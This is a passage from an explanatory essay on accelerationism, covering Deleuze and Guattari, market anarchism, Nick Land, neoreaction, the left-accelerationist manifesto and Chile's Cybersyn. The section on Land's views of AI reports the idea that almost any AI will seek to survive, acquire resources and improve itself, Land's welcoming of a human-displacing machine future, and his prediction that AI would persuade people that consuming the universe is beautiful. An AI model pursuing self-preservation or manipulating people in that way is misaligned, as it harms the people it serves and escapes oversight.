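# Anarcho-accelerationism and the wider accelerationist movement in debates about AI

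## What accelerationism means and where its anarchist version fits

Accelerationism is a family of positions holding that technological, economic or social change should go faster, or that nobody can stop it from speeding up. Its adherents have included Marxists, free-market supporters, feminists, artists and, most recently, people in the technology industry who want companies to build artificial intelligence quickly and under few rules. They disagree about much else, including what should accelerate and whether capitalism would survive the acceleration.

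Anarcho-accelerationism is a convenient name for accelerationist writing in favour of change that moves beyond both the state and capitalism, usually through free exchange and decentralised technology. It covers a loose set of texts, and hardly anyone has claimed the name. The texts draw on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who wrote together in France from the 1970s, and on left-wing market anarchism, a tradition that favours markets and opposes capitalism. The case for an anarchist accelerationism depends on those two positions being compatible, though to most readers they will sound contradictory.

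### How one word came to mean several things

The word "accelerationism" appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*, but its political use began with a critic, Benjamin Noys, who teaches critical theory at the University of Chichester. He used it in the title of a blog post in October 2008, according to the bibliography in Monoskop's *Accelerationism*, a page on an arts and humanities wiki. The definition that stuck came from Noys (2010), in *The Persistence of the Negative*, which applied the term to three French books of the 1970s. Deleuze and Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, Jean-François Lyotard followed with *Libidinal Economy* two years later, and *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, by Jean Baudrillard, came out in 1976. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. As Noys read them, the French writers wanted to break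 through that barrier by turning capitalism against itself. If capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, then radicals should push it further along. Noys criticized this attitude, which he summed up as "the worse the better".

Accelerationism was somewhat anarchist in mood from the start. When the French revolt of May 1968 ebbed, many on the left called for Maoist or Leninist discipline, while others took what Noys calls the "quasi-anarchist path of liberation from all structures of discipline". The three books came from the second group. The accelerationists expected revolt from whoever was most deeply inside the system, whereas the English-speaking New Left had hoped for it from students, peasants and the very poor, who were all supposedly outside it.

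Histories of the movement usually divide it into three waves, and Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist Heresy?*, puts the French books in the first. The second formed in the 1990s at the University of Warwick around the philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a process that speeds itself up, and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. Cunningham points out that Deleuze and Lyotard wrote soon after an uprising, whereas Land's circle wrote when free-market politics seemed to have no remaining rival. The third wave, in the 2010s, took its programme from a 2013 manifesto by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, which adopted for the left the term Noys had used as an insult. The division into left-accelerationism and right-accelerationism dates from then, and Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017),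 credits the manifesto with trying to separate the two.

Noys's definition of accelerationism has changed over fifteen years, with the emphasis moving from capitalism to technology. In 2010 he wrote about people who wanted to intensify capitalism until it broke. The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, a case study of the public influence of his research, describes accelerationism as a desire to escape insecure work by merging humans with technology. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to break through to a postcapitalist future.

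This makes it hard to say who is misusing the word. Maya B. Kronic co-edited the standard anthology of accelerationist writing, *#Accelerate* (2014). In a preface to its Korean translation, *Accelerationisms in the Plural* (2023), Kronic calls it a popular misunderstanding that accelerationists set out to make everything worse so that it can get better. This is odd, because Noys's original definition of the term was close to that idea, but it is fair to most of the people who adopted the label after 2013. In *No Speed Limit*, Shaviro (2015) gives a formula loose enough to fit many of them: "the only way out is the way through". He also remarks that the word seems to mean something different to each person who uses it.

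Neo-Nazis use "accelerationism" differently, to mean using violence to hasten the collapse of society. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes this "militant accelerationism" as a transnational movement of predominantly neofascist and white supremacist tactics. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 promoted it in his manifesto. The name may have reached the far right through Land's later politics, but the goal of a white ethnostate is directly opposed to anarchism.

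### "Accelerate the process"

Accelerationists of every kind go back to the same few lines of *Anti-Oedipus*, in which Deleuze and Guattari ask which path, if any, is revolutionary. A country could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised the Third World to do, which they liken to a revival of fascist economics. Or it could go further into "the movement of the market". They suggest that the uprooting markets cause may not yet have gone far enough. Their conclusion is "Not to withdraw from the process, but to go further", to "accelerate the process". They credit the phrase to Nietzsche, who was writing about the levelling of European man, not trade.

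Shaviro thinks readers have made far too much of this. The lines were partly a provocation in response to a particular proposal about development policy, and they are worded tentatively, as two questions followed by a "perhaps". Three years after the book appeared, the Khmer Rouge cut Cambodia off from the world market, with calamitous results. This gives the two authors' suspicion of withdrawal some basis, although Shaviro does not blame Amin for what happened. He adds, however, that many poorer countries opened themselves to the market from the 1980s onward and got stagnation and widespread poverty, so the later history does not vindicate either path.

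The slogan doesn't make clear what "the process" is, and explaining it requires two of the authors' terms. Deterritorialization is the uprooting of people, goods and desires from fixed places, roles and traditions. It happens to a farmhand's daughter when she leaves the village where everyone expected her to marry a neighbour and works for a wage in a city where nobody knows her family. Reterritorialization is the opposite movement, in which states, families, firms or property titles fix uprooted things in place again. If the daughter's new employer also owns the flat she rents, so that leaving the job would mean losing her home, she is about as stuck in the city as she was in the village.

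Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, gives the national example of the Thatcher and Reagan governments, which deregulated the economy while promoting "pseudo-Victorian" family and religious values. For Deleuze and Guattari, capitalism always does both and could not last without the second, so the combination was not an accident or hypocrisy.

"Accelerate the process" can therefore mean speeding up capitalism as a whole, or speeding up the uprooting while removing whatever fixes people in place again. Shaviro complains that Land ignored this fixing in place, called reterritorialization, and celebrated the rest. The anarchist version starts from the second reading and adds that the state does much of the reterritorializing.

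Deleuze and Guattari use a third term, axiomatic, to explain why capitalism does not break down under all this. An axiomatic is the set of adjustable rules by which capitalism and the state absorb whatever escapes them. *Anti-Oedipus* gives the example of invention. Capitalism frees science from the old customs that restricted a blacksmith's or an astronomer's knowledge. Yet a firm adopts a new machine only when it expects lower costs and a better rate of profit, and otherwise keeps using the old equipment. Deleuze and Guattari consider this dependence on profit a harsher constraint on scientists than the guilds were. Their later book, *A Thousand Plateaus*, gives political examples. After the First World War, under pressure from the Russian revolution and the Depression, capitalism acquired new rules about unions, unemployment and the role of government, and the New Deal was one of the places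 where they were tested.

This fits badly with "the worse the better". If the rules can always change, a crisis is an occasion for changing them. Deleuze and Guattari write that capitalism has no exterior limit, only an interior one, capital itself, which it keeps reproducing by pushing it further off. Noys is right that they took Marx's remark about the barrier seriously, but these pages describe no barrier that more capitalism would eventually break. *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a blogger's history of the movement, makes a similar point with another line from Deleuze and Guattari's book, that social machines "make a habit of feeding on the contradictions they give rise to". Anyone who wants to use the passage against capitalism has to name something other than speed that would damage it. For an anarchist, the obvious candidate is the removal of the state.

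### Markets without capitalism

Anarchism is the view that people can and should live together without a state, or any other body that rules them by force. Anarchists have never agreed about property. Anarcho-capitalists would abolish the state and leave capitalist property and firms as they are. Left-wing market anarchists would also abolish the state, but they hold that markets without it would undo capitalism, because profit, rent and workers' dependence on wages all rest on privileges that the state grants and enforces. Their forerunner was the American anarchist Benjamin Tucker, who called his position "anarchistic socialist".

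Market anarchists define a market as people exchanging things on terms they have agreed, and capitalism as a system in which a small number of owners, backed by law, collect profit and rent from everyone else. If a machine has no patent, for example, a rival can copy it and sell it for less, and the price falls towards the cost of making it. A patent lets the owner stop the rival in court and keep charging more. A market anarchist would therefore say that scrapping the patent gives you more market and less capitalism. Most socialists and most defenders of capitalism would find that claim baffling, because they tend to treat markets and capitalism as the same thing.

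Edmund Berger, a writer on Deleuze and Guattari, thinks their work already implies a distinction between markets and capitalism. In *The Distinction Between Markets and Capitalism*, Berger (2016) writes that capitalism relies on market mechanisms, but almost only under monopolistic competition, by which he means rivalry among a few very large firms.

*Anti-Oedipus* gives Berger some support. Deleuze and Guattari date the capitalist machine only from the point where money begets money and capital takes over production. Merchants had already bought cheap and sold dear for centuries in the gaps of non-capitalist societies, so trade is much older than capitalism and can exist without it. But the book also describes the "world capitalist market" itself as an axiomatic, more severe than any of the codes it replaced. That does not sound like free exchange held back by the state. Berger's distinction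 is a possible reading of the book, but a reader who did not already hold it might well miss it.

Shaviro raises a different doubt by disputing the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that prices combine people's scattered knowledge better than any planner could. He argues that markets are as prone to shocks and unintended results as plans are, and that big companies already do a great deal of central planning. A market anarchist can accept the point about companies and would blame the state for their size. The point about shocks is harder to answer because it would also apply to a market of small, equal traders. Abolishing privilege also would not guarantee that such a market stayed equal.

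### How far anyone uses the label

From the mid-2010s, people online began adding "/acc" to the names of things they wanted more of. Kronic's *Accelerationisms in the Plural* lists the results. The list includes the *Xenofeminist Manifesto* of the collective Laboria Cuboniks; gender acceleration (g/acc); "blaccelerationism" (bl/acc); unconditional accelerationism (u/acc); effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement for building AI fast; an "alignment" version from the musician Grimes; a defensive version (d/acc) from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; bio/acc; and cute/acc. It has no anarchist entry. Berger appears only for his discussions of unconditional accelerationism with the writer Vincent Garton.

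Kronic gave only examples, so the omission of an anarchist variety proves little by itself. Monoskop's long bibliography also omits it, though it includes black, feminist and occult varieties. Web searches for "anarcho-accelerationism" and "anarcho-accelerationist" turn up no manifesto and no group using the name. Someone on a forum has very probably used the word to describe themselves, but any movement behind it has left remarkably little trace.

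The nearest thing to an anarcho-accelerationist text on an anarchist site is *Accelerationism and the Need for Speed* (Culp, 2018), an essay hosted by the Anarchist Library. Andrew Culp, a theorist who also works on Deleuze, first published it in a philosophy journal. The essay deals with accelerationists in general and opens with the thesis that accelerationism has kept company with "sadists, fascists, technocrats, and utopians", a list that does not include anarchists.

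In *Deleuze, Guattari and Market Anarchism*, an essay for the Center for a Stateless Society (C4SS), which publishes left-wing market anarchists, Berger (2017) urges his readers to embrace the charge of accelerationism. He proposes looking for "the possibility of an accelerationism that is 'anarchistic-socialistic' in nature", borrowing the adjective from Tucker. This accelerationism would use markets and be hostile to present conditions. He distinguishes it from the neoliberal praise of deregulation and from accelerationists who want the state to direct technology, and he disparages "anarcho"-capitalists. This one essay is the closest the literature comes to a self-described anarchist accelerationism, and it presents the position only as a possibility.

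It also cannot rest on the authority of its French sources. Berger notes that Guattari once described his project as "autonomous-communist-anarchist", but he and Deleuze said little about anarchist thought, and late in life Deleuze said that both had remained Marxists, each in his own way.

### A corpse, with qualifications

By late 2025, even the main current of accelerationism looked finished. Noys published his essay that November as the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, his 2014 book against accelerationism, and he opens by asking why anyone would kick the corpse. He observes that few people still claim the position and that what remains of it on the left has become sober and restrained. Kronic, writing two years earlier, also saw left accelerationism in decline, but thought accelerationism as a whole was "alive, multiple, and unresolved" because of the online groups.

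Noys thinks accelerationism is still alive. He finds the word in use among far-right killers and in the upper levels of the corporate world, where effective accelerationists want AI free of regulation. He takes both as signs of right-accelerationism's strength. The arguments over large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have also made the old questions of whether machines will replace people and who controls the machines more pressing. Noys concedes that accelerationists were right to raise such questions and to object to the left's fear of technology, but he thinks they replaced that fear with an equally unexamined love of technology.

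Noys does not mention an anarchist accelerationism. The only anarchists in his essay are among the Italian Futurists, the artists who celebrated speed and machines before the First World War and who also included proto-fascists. He offers their history as a warning. He thinks their shared myth of the machine mattered more than their political differences and pushed aside the question of who should control technology. Noys favours democratic and collective control, which an anarchist who trusts in markets and decentralised tools would not readily accept.

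## Nick Land: capitalism as a process that speeds itself up

Nick Land takes "the process" that Deleuze and Guattari wanted to accelerate to be capitalism, which he thinks nobody controls. In his account, people who invent, trade and vote are helping to develop an economic and technical system that will eventually run without them, and he welcomes this. Later accelerationists have mostly defined themselves by how much of his argument they accept, and an anarchist can accept more of it than one might expect.

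### The Warwick group

Land taught philosophy at Warwick until 1998. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant, a feminist theorist of digital culture, founded the CCRU, whose members and associates included the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9. The group relied on amphetamines, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker article that the website Kritik Bakis reposted. Cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate or amplify themselves, seemed to them to explain genetics, heat and markets.

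Land's politics in those years sounded close to anarchism. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile from autumn 2025, describes a 1994 BBC documentary in which he said that societies, companies and computers were all moving from central command towards flat networks that change from the bottom up. In *Meltdown*, a talk he gave at Warwick the same year, Land described a "convergent anti-authoritarianism" that would disable every governing body. He called all political institutions targets and suggested starting with universities, including his own employer. But he rejected primitivism, which some anarchists embrace, and despised a left that he thought was siding with the state against deregulation.

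### The feedback loop

*Meltdown* reads like cyberpunk fiction and contains little step-by-step argument. Land explained his reasoning more plainly in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, which starts from two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback corrects a system's drift, as a thermostat does, while positive feedback makes a change produce more change in the same direction.

Two invented examples show the difference. A room is at 12 degrees, its thermostat is set to 20, and the heater closes half of the remaining gap every hour. The temperature rises to 16, then 18, then 19, in ever smaller steps. In the second example, a workshop sells £100,000 of goods a year. Its owner spends a tenth of each year's sales on better machines, and every pound spent adds a pound to yearly sales from then on. Sales rise to £110,000, then £121,000, and reach about £259,000 after ten years. If the machines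 also make it easier to build better machines, so that the growth rate starts at 10 per cent and rises by one point each year, sales reach about £386,000 after ten years. Without that extra effect, a tax that took half the money for machines would reduce the ten-year figure from £259,000 to about £163,000.

Land describes a loop in which sales pay for machines, machines make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods bring more sales. He writes that commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". In a workshop, the runaway lasts only while each new pound spent on machinery earns as much as the last. If returns fall as machines are added, growth levels off. Land's essay has no figures on these returns, and his case rests mostly on how modern history looks in broad outline.

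Unlike a thermostat, the loop has no target. "It grows in order to grow", Land writes, and he calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master". He describes the loop as nihilistic, meaning that it serves no value outside itself. As Epoch Magazine observes, Land increasingly treats traders, empires, factories and laws as surface effects and looks for their cause in the loop. Most histories of capitalism begin with these things instead.

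In Land's account, politics acts as a thermostat, keeping the process within human limits. *Meltdown* calls everything that does this the "Human Security System". Land claims there that capital escaped the control of its nominal owners in the late nineteenth century, and that fascism and social democracy were both allergic reactions to the escape. He groups them together because both tried to manage the economy for a population, taking no account of what either did to people. By 2017 he had added that deliberation is slow and the process keeps shortening the time available for it, so governments notice each change too late to stop it.

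The last step is machine intelligence. Firms replace workers with machines wherever the machines cost less, and Land expects machines to take over thinking as they took over weaving. People then become a "drag" on the system. The most quoted line in *Meltdown* is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Vincent Lê (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, traces this idea to I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who expected machines that could improve themselves to leave human intelligence far behind. They meant this as a warning, but Land recommended it. Lê attributes this to Land's long-held belief that human needs distort our view of reality, so that an intelligence without those needs would finally see it as it is.

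That is a separate and substantial premise. Someone could accept the whole account of the loop and still conclude that people should break it.

### What Land took from other writers

Land took the idea of deterritorialization, or uprooting, from Deleuze and Guattari, and calls it "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about". He dropped their idea of reterritorialization and treated complete uprooting as capitalism's destination. Lê explains that Deleuze and Guattari saw it instead as a limit that capitalism approaches but never reaches, because production still depends on families and states. They thought that going past this limit would bring social collapse and death.

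Lê put this to him in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Land replied that Deleuze and Guattari had "absolutely zero authority" and that he didn't care what they had wanted or what reservations they had. A philosopher may borrow half an idea, but whether capitalism can run without courts, families and borders is a question of fact, and Deleuze and Guattari's lack of authority over Land doesn't settle it.

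Later in the same conversation, Land partly retreated from this position. He said that societies keep trying to contain capitalism, and he wondered whether this was the reterritorialization question again. He cited the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, by way of Deleuze and Guattari, for the idea that all human societies are mechanisms for fending off capitalism, though Clastres, whom anarchists often claim as one of their own, had made that argument about the state. In Land's account, capitalism broke out in northern Italy because the city-states could not agree among themselves, and a military engineer turned away by one city could sell his invention to its rival. China, he said, was for centuries "stupendously good" at preventing it. This account makes capitalism much less inevitable than it is in the 2017 essay, since a world with no rival powers might shut it down. Land accepts the tension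 and compares it to the Calvinist problem of how people can act freely if God has already settled everything.

Land also draws on the Austrian economists, chiefly for Hayek's claim that prices combine people's scattered knowledge. If a frost ruins the coffee crop, the price rises and millions of people drink a little less coffee, though few of them know about the frost. The market has processed information and produced a response that nobody planned. Land concludes that a market is already a kind of artificial intelligence, and that computers are the same thing in a faster medium. He told Lê that Hayek was "the guy" for his instinct about order that arises without a planner, and that *Human Action*, the main treatise of Hayek's older colleague Ludwig von Mises, was unrivalled as a system.

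Mises and Hayek support Land less than this suggests. Lê points out that Mises repeatedly rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine and held that it always results from the decisions of individual people. Hayek valued prices because they help people pursue different aims side by side. Land added the idea that a market has a direction of its own, away from human aims.

### States run as companies

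The revolution the Warwick group expected did not happen. The CCRU had hoped that people online would dissolve into anonymous swarms. According to Compact, the dotcom crash came first, and then the social media of the 2000s tied people to their offline identities. Land had a breakdown, left academia and moved to Shanghai. In 2012 he published *The Dark Enlightenment*, a long online essay about the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. It became a founding text of neoreaction, a movement of bloggers who rejected democracy.

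Land argues in the essay that democracy discourages investment, because a politician who faces an election every few years will spend money on voters now that could have gone into technology later. He calls this "looting the future". Yarvin's remedy, which he named neocameralism, is for a company to own the state outright. Residents become customers who pay rent, and the chief executive governs well because a well-run territory earns more. Residents who dislike how he governs cannot vote him out, but they can leave, which neoreactionaries call "exit".

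Compact argues that Land's aim stayed the same despite what looks like a complete reversal. He still wanted to free capitalism from whatever held it back, and by the 2010s he blamed the progressive left in universities, media and government, which Yarvin had nicknamed "the Cathedral". Land also explained the change to Lê by saying that libertarians had spent decades explaining how capitalism ought to work and had got nowhere, because ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority that can withdraw it. In his view, capital is safe only as "sovereign property", which its owner can defend without anyone's permission, and in practice that means a company with an army.

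Left-wing market anarchists would agree that capitalist property depends on state power, but they want to remove that power, whereas Land wants to give capital its own state. No anarchist can accept this, because a neocameral state rules by force, charges everyone rent for living on its land and makes one owner the landlord, the legislator and the police. The right to leave is little use to someone who can't afford to move or whom no other company-state will admit. Land's underlying question is still awkward for market anarchists, because free exchange also needs somebody to stop theft, and whoever does that has power over the traders.

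Lê read the 2012 essay as an attack on treating equality as a dogma, and as dismissive of white nationalists, whose concerns Land thought trivial beside the arrival of AI. That reading has become harder to maintain. Matthew d'Ancona's late 2025 profile, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, reports that Land professes "race realism" and thinks ethnic groups differ in their average traits. In Monica Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (The Spectator, October 2025), Land worries that mass immigration will destroy liberal societies, which depend on "trust, continuity, procedural respect". This is a remarkable worry for a theorist of uprooting, since it implies that the process needs settled customs, much as Deleuze and Guattari had said.

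### Does capitalism really accelerate?

Mark Fisher, who had studied with Land and later moved to the left, made that criticism in his essay *Terminator vs Avatar* (2012). He admired Land's attacks on the academic left but thought Land had lost Deleuze and Guattari's most important insight, that capitalism uproots and re-fixes at the same time. Fisher added that a few near-monopolies dominate the real economy, which he called an "anti-market", and that its constant novelties conceal stagnation. Someone from Land's own circle was therefore drawing the distinction between markets and capitalism that anarchists rely on.

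Williams made the same objection in 2013. The most anyone could then hope for, he wrote, was "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". He accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since a society can move fast within limits that never change. The remark about gadgets has aged badly, since building AI infrastructure supplied almost forty per cent of American economic growth in 2025, according to the New Yorker article. His distinction has held up better, because very fast technology can evidently exist in a stuck society. Spike, an art magazine, suggests that Land's forecast came true, but less as a singularity than as what Fisher called "boring dystopia", with workers unprotected and human intellect wearing away.

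Lê has raised a different doubt, that firms hold technology back when it threatens their profits. Suppose a company earns £10 million a year from a product, and a better version would earn £12 million but end sales of the old one. Launching it costs £5 million, and the design will be out of date after a year. The company would gain £2 million in sales and lose £5 million, so it waits. A newcomer with no existing product would gain the full £12 million in sales, so it would launch at once. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a patent keeps the newcomer out, nobody launches. The objection is therefore strongest against monopolies, and a market anarchist would say that it is an objection to privilege rather than competition.

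Noys calls Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism", meaning that it puts French revolutionary philosophy in the service of the free-market programme of the 1980s. The comparison is more exact than it first appears. Margaret Thatcher's governments sold off public companies and also used a strong state, including the police, against striking miners. Land ignored the strong state in *Meltdown* and then called for one in *The Dark Enlightenment*. As an argument against Land, however, the label is close to guilt by association, and he might not object to it, since he now describes his outlook as "paleo-liberalism".

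Land answers such critics by arguing that technology and capitalism cannot be separated. The left-accelerationist manifesto of 2013 proposed to keep technology and discard capitalism, which Land dismissed as a "wholly artificial distinction". Anything that can keep social change accelerating, he wrote, will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". On this view, a firm that withholds an invention is another brake on capitalism, like a welfare state, rather than evidence against it.

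This makes the theory true by definition. If a planned economy or a network of cooperatives ever produced faster technical change than private firms do, Land would have to call it capital as well. A market anarchist could accept this definition and argue that exchange without patents or landlords might count as capital while containing very little that a socialist objects to. Land comes close to conceding this. He told Lê "I'm your brother" when speaking of communists who want markets to keep running until machines have made human labour obsolete, wherever they think this leads.

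Lê reports another criticism from the philosopher Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's collected writings. Brassier thinks capitalism depends on the ordinary psychology of brokers, managers and shoppers, and that someone who tries to advance an inhuman process by backing capitalists ends up serving human greed. Land would presumably reply that this dependence is temporary. When he visited Numerai, a hedge fund where AI makes the trades, the employee who most impressed him was a chief data officer working hard to automate his own job. But the fund's investors are still people who want money.

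### Land on the AI of 2025 and 2026

Land thinks large language models have vindicated him. *Meltdown* already favoured neural networks, which learn from examples, over AI built from rules that programmers write in advance. He told Compact that the rule-based kind had lost completely. Developers train a language model rather than program it, nobody knows what goes on inside, and he calls the result "triumphant liberal technology". He was right about neural networks, and early, in 1994. But he admires how a model learns, and AI development does not resemble the flat web he described to the BBC, because, as d'Ancona notes, a tiny group of people is shaping its future.

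He has been less sure about politics. In the early 2010s he had written off elections as a way of changing anything, but he told Compact that Donald Trump's return to office, with technology investors among his allies, was "a shock" that made him rethink his view. He conceded to Lê that the arrival of language models made the neoreactionaries' old despair about politics destroying capitalism look "a bit overstated".

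Land agrees with many of the people who fear advanced AI about what it will do. D'Ancona reports that Land got from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro the idea that almost any AI will try to survive, acquire resources and improve its own thinking, whatever its other goals. AI safety researchers use the same idea as a reason for caution. Land told Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous", since both try to make a self-improving system serve human ends. The analogy depends on his premise that capitalism is an AI. Someone who thinks a market is just people trading can support regulating AI but not markets, or markets but not AI.

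Land does not promise that the acceleration will be pleasant. He told Sobchak that it "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He said people can move with the process but can't command it. In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the magazine Aeon, Lê contrasts effective accelerationists' promise that AI will make human life better with what he calls Land's "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has nevertheless listed Land as a patron saint of his own techno-optimism. Land told Compact he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the industry.

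Early in 2026 Land visited San Francisco, where the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney gave a party for him. The guests included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to the New Yorker article, several of them wanted to know what would happen next. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. She said she felt an urge to make it stop and see beauty more. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful.

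## The left-accelerationist manifesto and William Gillis's anarchist reply

Land treats technology and capitalism as one thing, so he thinks nobody could keep the first and discard the second. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, two political theorists, founded left-accelerationism on the opposite view. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking, they proposed that the left take over the technology capitalism has produced and use it to build a planned economy. William Gillis wrote a long anarchist reply for C4SS, *Highly Derivative* (2015), reviewing the manifesto and the anthology *#Accelerate*. He shared much of the programme but didn't want the planning or the accelerationist name.

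Williams and Srnicek wrote the manifesto out of disappointment with the left. In *Speed Trials* (2015), their conversation with the curator Mohammad Salemy, Williams recalls a 2009 conference of famous communist thinkers who had no strategy for the worst crisis of capitalism in seventy years. Srnicek had been through student occupations and Occupy London, and wanted to know why nothing had changed after so many people had mobilised.

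### Steering as well as speed

Their main argument comes from Marx, who held that property laws at first help production grow and later become its "fetters". Shaviro (2015), in *Accelerationism Without Accelerationism*, gives current examples: intellectual property laws cripple the flow of information, and companies such as Apple and Google take the profits from publicly funded research. Srnicek's example is clean energy, which keeps getting cheaper while firms invested in fossil fuels slow its spread. Williams and Srnicek also cite John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would one day work three hours a day, and ask why work has instead spread into every part of life.

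The manifesto's complaint that Land confused speed with acceleration depends on its definition of acceleration. It calls acceleration "navigational", meaning that a society can choose its direction and discover new ones. Under capitalism, in its account, society only moves faster in a fixed direction. Gillis objects that the manifesto has dropped the ordinary definition, the rate at which speed changes, which suits Land's theory better. But in physics a change of direction is also an acceleration, even at constant speed, so the manifesto's usage is less loose than he thinks.

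Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek want to use the existing infrastructure as "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism" rather than smash it. For example, a retailer's software for predicting what a district will order next week could also help a public body distribute medicines. They deny being techno-utopians and say technology will never be enough without political action.

The action the manifesto proposes would worry an anarchist. Williams and Srnicek think it naive to expect people to create a new economy spontaneously after a revolution, so they want planning, supported by economic models and large-scale data analysis. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies. They think secrecy, hierarchy and exclusion have some place in effective politics, and they call for a "collectively controlled legitimate vertical authority" alongside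 looser networks. They also quote Lenin, who wrote in 1918 that socialism needs "planned state organisation" and that it was not worth "wasting two seconds" on people who don't understand this, including anarchists. Gillis does not mention the quotation, although it would have supported his argument.

In the medium term, the manifesto calls for bringing the media under popular control and linking scattered, insecure workers into a class that can act together. It also calls for a left-wing equivalent of the Mont Pelerin Society, the club of free-market intellectuals whose ideas were on the fringe after the Second World War but became government policy around 1980. Shaviro doubts that the left can copy this, because the free-marketeers had rich backers whose interests they served.

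### Folk politics

The manifesto opposes what it calls "folk politics" on the left, a term that covers localism, direct action and a refusal of all hierarchy. In *Inventing the Future*, the book that grew out of the manifesto, Srnicek and Williams (2015) say folk politics leaves movements unable to "scale up, create lasting change or expand beyond particular interests". They quote an activist who was at the 2001 Summit of the Americas, where protesters pulled down the fence protecting 34 heads of state. The way to the convention centre was then clear, but most of the protesters climbed onto the fallen fence and stopped there, because the usual script for a protest went no further.

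Their other cases are small victories within large defeats. British campaigners saved individual hospitals while plans to privatise the health service went ahead. An American project, Rolling Jubilee, raised money to pay off poor people's debts, which Srnicek and Williams say meant accepting that the debts were legitimate. They don't think it is enough to explain these defeats by saying that states and corporations have become too strong, since workers in the late nineteenth century faced governments willing to kill them and still won lasting gains.

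Shaviro finds this argument "irrefutable", though he expects anarchists to dislike it. He objects to the name, which comes from "folk psychology", a dismissive term that some philosophers use for everyday beliefs about the mind. He points out that a way of understanding things can be incomplete without being a delusion.

"Irrefutable" is too generous. The cases show that movements without leaders lost, but they don't show that movements with leaders would have won. Williams and Srnicek themselves describe left-wing parties as empty of radical thought and trade unions as "sclerotic", though both have officers, budgets and chains of command. The nineteenth-century comparison is better evidence, but it only shows that something other than repression has changed, not that hierarchy is what's missing.

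*Inventing the Future* hardly uses the word "accelerationism". In an endnote, Srnicek and Williams blame the "miasma of competing understandings" around the word and say they still hold the ideas. The book's four demands are full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Srnicek later said that he did not want everything to go faster anyway, since a shorter working week would slow people's lives down. Shaviro writes that without the word and the manifesto style, the proposals seem "downright moderate and reasonable". When Gillis attacked the label in his August 2015 review, its best-known users were about to drop it.

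### Project Cybersyn

The manifesto's model for planning is Project Cybersyn, a computer system that Salvador Allende's socialist government tried to build in Chile. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to companies. Beer was mainly interested in how an organisation could stay stable while its parts kept their autonomy.

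The team had time on one mainframe computer and the use of 400 telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines. An earlier government had bought the machines and left them in storage. Factories were to report their figures daily, and statistical software would check whether unusual figures were significant. If a cement works that normally made 100 tonnes a day reported 80, the program would estimate whether this was one bad day, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. Officials could then concentrate on the factories in most trouble instead of trying to supervise all of them. The plans also included an economic simulator, for testing long-term policies, and an operations room where officials would see the results.

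In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where to send fuel and raw materials. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina credits it with helping the government to survive. Flores still thought the project useful after the strike, but he came to see that it could not solve problems as large as Chile's, including runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit and the falling price of copper. The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, and *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) notes that Chile never completely implemented the system.

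Gillis can hardly believe that the manifesto cites Chile's Cybersyn project favourably. Williams and Srnicek attribute its failure, and that of similar Soviet experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, to the "political and technological constraints" of the time, which Gillis calls science denial. He is wrong about Chile, where the United States cut off credit and funded the opposition, and a coup then stopped the work before the project could show whether it could plan an economy. Williams and Srnicek's explanation is weaker for the Soviet experiments, which no coup interrupted.

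Gillis's argument about what the system measured is better. Cybersyn tracked factory output, and Beer did not propose extending it to distribution and consumption until December 1972. Gillis doubts that such a system could respond to the many different things people want. He grants that a modern Cybersyn might prevent famine, because hunger is fairly constant and food production involves relatively few variables. The strike was a similar problem, since the government knew what it needed to move and lacked only information about roads and trucks.

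Planning quickly gets harder as the number of products grows. If any two products might substitute for each other, a planner with 10 products has 45 pairs to consider, and one with a million has about 500 billion. Faster computers help with these comparisons, but they help less with products nobody has invented yet, or with people who find out what they want only when they see it for sale. Gillis considers these physical limits, like the limits on energy, and accuses Marxists of ignoring them since Hayek.

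### Markets against capital

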